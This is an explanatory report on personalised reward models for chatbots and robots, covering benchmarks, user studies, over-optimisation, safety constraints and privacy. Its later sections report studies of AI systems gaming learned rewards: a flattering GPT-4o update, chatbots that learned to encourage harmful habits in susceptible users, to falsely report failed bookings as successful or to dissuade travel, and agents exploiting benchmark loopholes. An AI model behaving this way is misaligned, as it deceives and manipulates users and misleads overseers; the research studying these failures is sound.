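The choice of method matters most when users strongly disagree. On P-SOUPS, a method that only added the user's identity number to the prompt did no better than guessing, and the best method beat it by 36 percentage points. The best method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR.

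TL;DR also shows how much a better shared model might achieve. The majority's choice matched each person's own choice at least 81% of the time, yet no method correctly predicted more than 68% of individual choices. The 81% is somewhat inflated, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Even so, many of the errors were probably failures to predict preferences these people shared, and predicting those requires no personal data.

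Averages also hide the users who need personalisation most. In Personal-LLM, the simulated user with the most unusual tastes agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than chance. The shared model with user vectors predicted 57%, and a separate model predicted 71%, so the method with the best average was not the best for this user.

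GPO learns from many users how to predict a new user's choices from a few examples. With 30 comparisons from each new user in Personal-LLM, it predicted 83% of their choices, compared with 74% for the pooled model and 73% for copying the reward of the most similar existing user.

### The personalisation tax

A reward model fitted to one user may get worse at judging things that matter to everyone, such as whether a reply is safe. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that scored 92% for safety and 84% for reasoning and trained it further on users' choices. They report that its scores then declined by up to 20%, a loss they call the *personalisation tax*.

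| Further training on | Safety, individual models | Safety, pooled model | Reasoning, individual models | Reasoning, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |

The pooled model lost more than the individual models on every dataset, so "personalisation tax" is a misleading name. The losses seem to come from further training on these choices, whether or not the training separates the users. The individual models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Their only 20-point drop was on ordinary chat, after training on P-SOUPS.

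The individual models lost nothing on TL;DR, the only dataset with real people's preferences, though there was little for them to learn from it. These results don't show that a personal reward is less safe than a pooled one. A company should still repeat its safety tests after fitting any reward to users' choices, and adding a fixed safety term might limit the loss.

### Two good answers, one reader

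*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a checklist of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that met the checklist and one that avoided it.

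Five people divided the answers among themselves and scored them from 1 to 5. When they criticised an answer, the researchers had it rewritten, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. In the final set, the answers tailored to the user averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the checklist, and the others about 1.5. The gap in general quality was much smaller. For helpfulness, the tailored answers averaged at least 4.89 in each subject and the others at most 4.55.

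| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Best personalised reward model | 60.0% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the user's checklist | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best score without the checklist was 75.94%, from a general model. Some personalised models improved with a different underlying language model or an added description of the user, but none scored above 71%.

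This is weak evidence against personal rewards, because most of the models received no information about the user. In the first row, Gemini-3-Flash received only a question and two answers. It could beat guessing because what one person wants often overlaps with what most people want. Each user also contributed only one question, so methods that normally learn from a person's past choices had none to use. The researchers adapted these methods to work without that history and trained them on other people's comparisons.

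Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. Some of the right answers could also be identified by their writing style. A simple classifier trained on other pairs from the benchmark picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of".

In the last row of the table, the model had the checklist and almost always chose correctly, so the difficulty lies in finding out what the person wants. Pasting a user's old posts into the prompt made reward models less accurate. When a second model first turned the posts into a checklist, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. It would be simpler to ask users who can say what they want.

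### Accurate rewards and better answers

A reward model can predict a user's choices well and still be a poor guide for a chatbot. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied this with *reward-guided decoding*, which avoids retraining the chatbot for each user. At each step, the chatbot proposes several possible next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest

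score = log(probability of the token) + λ × (personal reward)

where λ sets how much the reward counts. The reward model therefore has to judge unfinished replies, although users compared finished ones.

Rezk and colleagues measured how often this combined score ranked the reply a user preferred above the one they rejected. These are results for the largest chatbot they tested on TL;DR:

| Reward | Accuracy of the reward alone | Accuracy of the combined score |
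|---|---|---|
| LoRE (a personal blend of shared rewards) | 83% | 81% |
| A small network per user | 77% | 55% |
| One pooled reward | 74% | 60% |
| VPL | 69% | 61% |
| PReF | 65% | 50% |
| No reward | – | 65% |

Only LoRE improved on the chatbot's own ranking. Across three sizes of chatbot, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31. Kendall's τ counts pairs in the same way as the trajectory alignment coefficient. Between two of these methods, the one with the more accurate reward would also be the better guide only 54% to 66% of the time.

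On PRISM, the pooled reward was the most accurate, at 78%, and the best personal reward, PReF, reached 74%. New users had only about 15 comparisons each, and the researchers kept some of these for testing, so little data was left to train the personal rewards. Kang calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, citing this study.

Ranking existing replies is a different task from writing a good one, so Rezk and colleagues had chatbots write titles for research abstracts and compared the wording with the published titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, putting relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt scored about three points higher than the best personal reward on a measure of shared words. That measure is crude, since an author might like a title that shares few words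 with the published one. Larger chatbots might also behave differently.

General rewards have the same problem. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of Chinese language models, notes that a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily train a better chatbot. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the least accurate of six general reward models led to the second-best answers. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it trained the chatbot. With only six models, correlations this small could easily be due to chance, though Ma, Gao and colleagues consider their benchmark a good predictor because it did better than earlier ones.

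### Learning about users from their conversations

Many chatbots try to infer what users want from ordinary conversations instead of asking them to compare replies. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined this using 550 conversations from 50 real users. It divided the task into three steps: inferring lasting facts about the user, deciding which facts matter for a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

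Language models had trouble with every step. The share of inferred facts that recruited raters doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common mistake was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. The raters considered about 20% of the facts relevant to new requests, while the models selected 40% to 60%.

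In the third step, the researchers gave five language models the facts that most raters had considered relevant. Three raters compared 80 pairs of personalised and generic answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, including ties. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation.

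Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than the human raters did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of them rated answers higher when they mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning. The human raters showed almost no such preference. A company that relied on these judges could end up with a chatbot that repeatedly tells users what it knows about them.

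Reward models trained on the human ratings made predictions that correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. The raters' agreement with each other was similar, at 0.33. Averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise, however, so by a standard approximation, a model that had fully learned the raters' shared view would reach a correlation of about 0.77.

The raters were judging on behalf of strangers, so they could tell whether an answer used a fact sensibly, but not whether the person who had asked would have liked it. The answers also came from prompting, without a personal reward. The study is therefore better evidence against inferring tastes from chat logs and using language models as judges than against fitting rewards to a person's own choices.

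### When users judge for themselves

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked users directly. They invited back 530 of the people who had rated chatbot replies for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. Most versions used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Version | Favourite after the first reply | Final rating out of 100, relative to the generic version |
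|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the person's own past ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned to everyone's past ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The researchers tuned the first two versions directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The personal version also learned a vector for each user, so it tests much the same idea as a personal reward.

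Tuning to everyone's pooled ratings produced three-quarters of the improvement. Personal tuning added another 1.5 points out of 100, which was statistically significant. But after full conversations, people didn't rank the personal version first significantly more often than the pooled one.

Most of the positive user studies, including Shenfeld and colleagues' test of PReF and the exoskeleton studies, lack this comparison. *PRISM-X* suggests that much of the gains in these studies could come from learning what people in general like.

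Personal tuning might do better in other conditions, such as with more ratings per person. PRISM participants had given only about 46 each on average. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled version may already have been partly personal. If people return to the same topics, a model can learn to answer each kind of question in the way that the people who ask it prefer. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation for the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had described two years earlier still applied.

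Both tuned versions wrote longer replies than the generic one, and each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personal version kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled version lost more of its lead. The 1.5 points may therefore understate the benefit of the personal part. The version with a written description scored low largely because its replies were shorter, so its score doesn't contradict Rezk and colleagues' success with examples in the prompt.

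Personalisation may matter more for devices such as exoskeletons than for chatbots, because a step length has to suit the user's body. To test this, researchers would have to let exoskeleton users compare their personalised settings with the best shared one.

A single session also can't show how people will feel about a personalised machine later. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Those with a personalised chatbot differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. If using a machine changes its user, a reward fitted at the start may need refitting.

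### What simulated users can show

Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each participant's profile and had it talk to the four versions and rank them. Overall, the simulated users ranked the versions in the same order as the real people did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Giving GPT-4o the person's actual conversations raised this to 40%.

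Real people weren't fully consistent either. They ranked their highest-rated version first 69% of the time. That is a more realistic target than 100%, but the simulated users were still far below it.

A simulation can reproduce a group's overall preferences while getting many individuals' preferences wrong. Suppose 60% of residents prefer path B, and a simulator assigns that preference to 60% of them at random. It reproduces the overall split exactly, but on average it assigns the correct preference to only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of residents. Such a simulation could help a manufacturer choose a fixed reward, but would be almost useless for checking a personal one.

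The simulated users were also biased by the order in which the versions were listed, which was random. They ranked the version listed first as the best 45% of the time and the version listed last only 7% of the time. Real people chose the version in each position as the best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users also resembled each other more than real people did, and agreed with the chatbot much more readily. Newer simulators may be better, since this one was an older model working from a short profile.

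Simulated users are still useful for testing whether a method works at all. Researchers know what a simulated user likes, so they can check whether the method learns it and count how many answers it needs. A method that can't tell apart the sharply opposed users of P-SOUPS will probably work poorly for real people, whose differences are subtler. But simulated users can't show how much real people disagree or how consistent they are, because the researchers built those properties in.

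Results from simulated users can therefore make personalisation look more valuable than it is. When a language model played PRISM participants, it preferred PReF's replies to unpersonalised ones 80% of the time after ten answers. In *PRISM-X*, real participants' first choices imply that they would prefer the personal version to the generic one about 59% of the time. The two studies used different methods and chatbots, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the simulator's error. But a manufacturer that saw only the 80% figure would probably expect too much from personalisation. It could use simulated residents to rule out methods that don't work, but it would need real residents to find out whether a personal b is better than 0.2.

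## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised

A machine that maximises a learned reward searches for the option that scores highest, which may be good or may only be overrated by the reward model. The harder the machine searches, the more overrated options it finds, a problem researchers call *over-optimisation*.

### How much of the gain is real

Suppose the cup-carrying arm plans 16 paths and takes the one that the reward model scores highest. Each score is the path's true quality, as the resident would judge it, plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed, quality with a standard deviation of 1 and error with a standard deviation of s.

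*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for this case. If a path scores x points above average, its true quality is on average only x/(1 + s²) points above average.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the apparent gain is 1.77 × √(1 + s²) and the true gain is 1.77/√(1 + s²).

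| s | Picks the better of two paths | Apparent gain | True gain | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 | 20% |

A perfect reward model would give a gain of 1.77. As s rises, the winning path's score rises but its true quality falls, so a high score does not show that the path is good.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's error to its accuracy, which is easier to measure. On PRISM, the personal rewards of Cai and colleagues predicted about 65% of users' choices. If users always picked the reply they truly preferred, s would be about 2 and four-fifths of any apparent gain would be illusory. If they did so only 82% of the time, as in the cup example, s would be about 1.1.

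### Why more searching can do harm

In the normal case, searching more paths never lowers the true gain. At s = 2, going from 16 paths to 1,000 raises it from 0.79 to 1.45. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, more optimisation eventually made the result worse. They used a large reward model in place of the human, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised chatbots against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

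One explanation for why optimising a learned reward goes wrong is that the search leads to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer replies were better in the training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer replies well after the extra length stops helping.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a rise can turn into a fall. A chatbot writes a good reply (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it gets the two common replies in the right order and overrates the rare one. If the system picks the highest-scoring reply from several attempts, the averages are:

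| Attempts | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Four attempts usually include a good reply and seldom the poor one, but a hundred attempts include the poor one 87% of the time, and it always gets the highest reward when it appears.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a learned reward stays useful when extreme quality is more common than extreme error, but becomes useless or even harmful when extreme error is more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same problem when chatbots are trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

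Reward models still make errors that a chatbot could exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The models failed to prefer the sound answer in 16% to 32% of pairs, and several did worse than chance on particular kinds of flaw. One model preferred the sound answer in only 21% of the pairs where the other answer lacked caveats. The researchers designed these pairs to fool reward models, so ordinary answers would probably fool them less often.

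### Why scarce personal data makes it worse

Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data raised true scores and reduced over-optimisation. The 2,000 figure doesn't apply to personal rewards that fit only a few weights on top of a shared model, but more data helps there in the same ways.

In Park and colleagues' analysis, the personal part of the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. Suppose that all the error is personal and that s is 2 after ten answers. It would fall to 1 after 40 answers and to 0.5 after 160. With 16 paths to choose from, the resident would have to answer those 150 extra questions to double the true gain from 0.79 to 1.58.

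An error in a personal weight also affects every plan that uses it. If ten answers lead the program to overestimate a resident's b, every path the arm plans will be too slow.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the best true gain achievable with M comparisons grows roughly as √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The amount of optimisation the data can support grows roughly as log M, and a system that goes further risks over-optimising.

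Their experiments covered that range, and the formula fitted well, although plain log M fitted the smallest reward models almost as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, supplied the choices. If the formula held for very small numbers, which they didn't test, going from 5 answers to 20 would help nearly as much as going from 600 to 300,000. That would be a good reason to ask each user for a few more answers.

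A pooled reward has its own errors, and for a user with unusual tastes, the difference between those tastes and the average acts as another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooling makes rewards easier to exploit, because averaging contradictory answers creates accidental patterns that training can find. So even when data is scarce, a personal reward has the smaller s if the error from having few answers is smaller than the user's distance from the average.

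### When the user's approval is the reward

More data wouldn't help if users approve of replies that harm them, because a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly can still steer a chatbot towards those replies.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

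Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.9. The frank reply has the higher combined score if the ratings get less than half the weight of the main signal. Above half, the flattering reply scores higher.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the GPT‑4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

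All users got the same update, so this was a failure of pooled feedback. OpenAI responded partly by planning more personalisation, such as a choice of personalities. That would let people avoid a tone they dislike, but a model trained on a reward fitted to one person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still flatter that person if they rewarded flattery. OpenAI might also take longer to notice the flattery, because it spotted the April problem within days partly by watching how everyone was using the same model.

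In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about problems such as drug use as they might to a therapist, and just 2% of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged the habit only with them.

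Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement gains a chatbot one point from each of them but loses it one point from anyone else. A chatbot that encourages everybody loses 0.96 points per user on average, while one that can tell users apart gains 0.02 by encouraging only the susceptible ones. Paid raters offer some protection, since the chatbot usually has no information about the person rating it.

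Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when all users were susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference. Williams and colleagues expect that using a separate model for each user would make these effects worse.

Simulated ratings can't show how many real people would reward such replies, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But in another of their settings, users didn't have to be gullible for the chatbot to learn to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It learned this because users couldn't see the error and rated honest reports badly.

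Information about the user can encourage flattery even without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that chatbots tended to agree with a user more when they had a remembered profile of that user, although Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 did not. To check whether the profile's content matters, developers can ask the same questions with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a very different person's profile, as in the test design of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

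### When preferences change

Refitting a personal reward when tastes change usually means giving old answers less weight, which leaves fewer useful answers and raises s again.

The harder case is a machine that changes its user's preferences. Suppose the arm's reward is always calculated using the resident's current b. Its best path at b = 0.3 earns 0.5 points, and the same path earns 5.5 at b = 0.5. An arm trained over months could therefore increase its reward by making the resident more nervous of it, which would raise b.

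Using the resident's original b would remove that incentive, but the arm would ignore the change if the resident grew comfortable with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a machine should aim for when people's preferences can change. All eight either permit influence that people wouldn't want or make the machine too cautious. Training over shorter periods helps somewhat, because an arm that maximises its reward for a single delivery gains nothing by influencing how the resident will feel next month.

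Refitting can also reinforce a bias. In Williams and colleagues' political setting, the chatbot learned to agree with users' views however extreme they were. Users who see only agreeable replies can compare only those, so their comparisons can't show whether they would have valued a good counterargument. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that chatbots recognise a user's political views but also introduce others where appropriate, which a reward fitted only to approval gives them no incentive to do.

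### Written rewards and more capable machines

Fixed formulas written by people fail under optimisation too. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained increasingly capable agents on them, mostly by using larger neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in four of those five the true reward dropped suddenly as capability increased.

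One of the rewards was for cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the formula rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If the tenth car stays on the slip road and the others drive at 60 km/h, the average is 54 km/h, so the formula gives a higher reward even though the tenth car never arrives.

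Testing only the smaller networks would have given a designer no warning. In most cases the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so checking that they usually agreed wouldn't have helped either. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each network with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task.

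They chose these flaws deliberately, so five in nine isn't a typical failure rate. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in a wide range of simulated environments when they optimised imperfect rewards beyond a critical point. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted how often AI agents passed tests by exploiting loopholes. On five benchmarks, the rate generally rose from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The testing conditions varied, so the trend is less certain.

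The insulin example complicates the comparison between fixed and personal rewards. Its formula rewarded lowering a patient's health risk, and the larger networks did this well but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues calculated that the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. The formula may be right for a patient who can easily pay, but it is misspecified for one who can't, and a more capable machine makes the outcome worse for that patient.

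A flaw in a fixed reward affects every user, which makes it easier to notice. But a manufacturer with 10,000 personalised rewards could have a few dozen bad ones and still see excellent average results.

### Pulling personal weights towards the average

The simplest remedy is to distrust unusual estimates that rest on little evidence. Suppose residents' values of b average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. One resident's answers point to 0.5, but with a standard error of 0.2. The best compromise moves from the average towards the resident's own estimate by

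0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

of the distance between them, which gives b = 0.26. With four times as many answers, the standard error falls to 0.1, the share rises to one half and b becomes 0.35. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of Bayesian correction as the obvious fix for ordinary random error, but notes that it is often too hard to compute. It also works only if the assumed spread of preferences is right. A resident whose true b is 0.5 will at first find the arm too close, so shrinkage works least well for the people who most need a personal reward.

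Cai and colleagues' shared starting weights have a similar effect, because a few answers change them only slightly. Without the shared start, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63%. For the tenth of users with the least accurate predictions, it fell from 38% to 36%. Both of these figures are below chance, although selecting the worst tenth after the test exaggerates how bad they are. The experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the shared start would also make the rewards more reliable when optimised.

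### Combining several reward models

Averaging four reward models with independent errors halves s. At s = 1, this would raise the true gain for the best of 16 paths from 1.25 to 1.58. If all four models share half of the error variance, the gain would rise only to about 1.39.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared such ensembles with a method that trains several specialised parts of one network and then merges them, so the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. They optimised small chatbots and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. With a single reward model, the chatbots' scores from this stand-in rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the scores peaked higher and fell much less. The better versions of the merged model also generally beat ensembles of four models.

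The single model was a weak baseline. In a separate test of helpfulness, it agreed with people's choices only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The larger model had also learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

For a personal reward, the main difficulty is the error that the models share. Four models fitted to the same ten answers all lack the information missing from those answers, and averaging the models can't supply it. Their disagreements can still be useful, because they show where the ten answers leave the resident's taste uncertain. The arm could avoid paths on which the models disagree, or ask the resident another question.

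### Stopping sooner

In the example with three replies, choosing from four attempts worked better than choosing from 100. Limiting optimisation is therefore an easy remedy, but someone has to know where to stop.

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour had the same effect as ending training early. For the same amount of change, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

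In practice nobody can see the true score, so the only way to find its peak is to keep asking people. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh feedback between rounds of training raises the final true score in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so four rounds would bring twice the benefit of two. A company can hire raters to give this feedback for a shared reward, but only the resident can give it for a personal one.

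Karwowski and colleagues propose maximising the worst-case reward across the reward functions that might be true. This resembles the method used by the robot that avoided lava because its designer had never mentioned lava, and it has the same risk of being too cautious.

### Safety rules that personal weights can't override

Some outcomes are bad regardless of a user's tastes, and a shared safety reward can cover them. How the system combines this reward with the personal one matters a great deal.

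Suppose the manufacturer subtracts 10 points for any path that comes within 8 cm of a resident's face. With the original weights and b = 0.2, the one-second path that brushes the resident's cheek drops from −1 to −11, and the arm avoids it. If a resident's answers then suggest great impatience, and the program sets the weight on seconds to −5, the 4-second path scores −18 and the 7-second path −30. The path that brushes the cheek scores −15, so the arm takes this dangerous path despite the penalty.

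A strict rule avoids this. If the arm discards every path within 8 cm before it applies the personal reward, no set of weights can make it choose one. The rule also protects the resident if the program misreads a few hasty answers.

For chatbots, the rule is harder to write. To counter gamed answers, Liu and colleagues find the patterns that fool a reward model and remove them from its final layer. This raised the models' preference for sound answers by 21 percentage points on the flaws it targeted and mostly preserved their performance elsewhere. Engineers could apply the same edit to each user's vector in a model that has them, but the researchers tested it only on ordinary reward models.

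Williams and colleagues tried two shared protections. Mixing in general safety data, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training examples, did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful habits, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather.

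## What a personal reward reveals about its user

More answers make a personal reward harder to exploit, but they also reveal more about the user to whoever holds them. A resident with b = 0.5 is probably afraid of machinery near their face. A high weight on the cup's tilt might mean that the resident fears spills or has a tremor.

### What providers collect

Pairwise comparisons are only part of the data. A chatbot that infers its users' tastes needs their conversations. An exoskeleton records how its wearer moves, and the people tuning it may also measure breathing or fatigue. Even a choice between two replies usually comes with the message they answer. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset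 Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but the details together could identify the person.

A company could delete all of this after fitting the reward and still have a profile of the user, because the user vector is itself a profile. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a method called PAL, in which the vector is a set of weights over typical preference profiles, so a user might be 70% one type and 30% another. Other methods produce vectors without labels, but anyone who has the shared part of the model can see which replies score highest with a given vector.

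In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), a language model reads just one pairwise comparison and describes a person whose interests or personality would explain the choice. Many people could have made the same choice, so the description may well be wrong, but a company might still act on it. The researchers avoided inferring race and other protected traits to limit stereotyping.

### What researchers have recovered

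*Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier studies in which user vectors from recommender systems leaked private traits, and another that inferred users' gender from their ratings. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) inferred gender from the recommendations users received, with about 65% accuracy on data from the music service Last.fm. This is a modest result, since always guessing the more common gender would be right at least half the time. Movement data may also reveal personal traits. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) tests whether vectors that identify people by behaviour such as gaze also contain their gender, age, height and weight.

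Another kind of leak shows whether a particular comparison was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, measured this with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the score was 0.93 when they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model directly on the preferences, and 0.52 when they first fitted a reward model and then trained the language model against it. On film reviews, an easier task, the scores were 0.56 and 0.51, in the same order. The test assumed access to an earlier version of the model, so the researchers treat its results as a practical upper limit.

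The 0.52 result is encouraging for systems that keep the reward model private. It provides little evidence about the reward model itself, which was trained directly on the comparisons and which Feng and colleagues didn't test. Their analysis also suggests that the risk is higher with smaller datasets, and a personal reward may be learned from only ten answers.

### What a fixed reward avoids

A fixed b = 0.2 needs no record of residents' choices. The manufacturer may have collected some preference data to pick that number, but it can do so once, from volunteers who don't have to be residents.

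Retuning a reward by hand for one user also reveals something about that user. If a therapist raises b to 0.3 for a resident who flinches, the setting reveals the same fear as a learned 0.3 would. A written rubric for one user may reveal more than a vector, since anyone can read it. Privacy therefore depends more on whether a reward is personal than on whether a person wrote it or a program learned it.

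Models trained with fixed rewards can also leak information about their training data. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) looks for traces of particular training examples in models trained with automatic checks, a kind of fixed reward that needs no preference data. But if the examples are mathematics problems, identifying them doesn't reveal anyone's preferences.

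### Randomised response

Removing names doesn't help the engineer with Parkinson's disease, so researchers look for protection that holds whatever an observer already knows. *Differential privacy* provides it by adding randomness to a computation and limiting how much one person's data can change the result. For any two datasets that differ only in the protected data, and any possible result,

P(result with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result with the other) + δ

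The number ε is the privacy level, and a lower ε means stronger protection. The number δ allows for rare failures, and the training studies below set it to 1 in 100,000.

The simplest method is *randomised response*, a survey technique from 1965. The resident picks a path on a tablet, which sometimes reports the opposite choice, so nobody who sees the report can be sure what the resident chose. The tablet reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. A report of "path B" is then about 2.7 times (0.73/0.27) as likely from someone who chose B as from someone who chose A. The exact ratio is e, the maximum the definition allows when ε = 1 and δ = 0.

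The manufacturer can still learn about the group. If 60% of residents choose path B, about 54.6% of the reports will be for B, because 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.546. The manufacturer can work backwards from 54.6% to recover the 60%.

This correction also magnifies chance variation. The gap between the two kinds of report is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 of what it would be with honest answers. For the same precision, the manufacturer therefore needs about 4.7 times as many answers (1/0.46²) when preferences are near even, and about 7 times as many for a resident who picks path B 82% of the time.

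| Privacy level | Chance of a true report | Answers needed to replace one honest answer | Most that an observer's odds can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 | 20 times |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 2,981 times |

### Protecting an answer or a person

A privacy level of 1 per answer protects each answer well, but the resident's protection weakens with every answer because the levels add up. Ten answers give the resident a level of 10. An observer who sees eight reports of path B out of ten can be fairly confident that the resident prefers that path.

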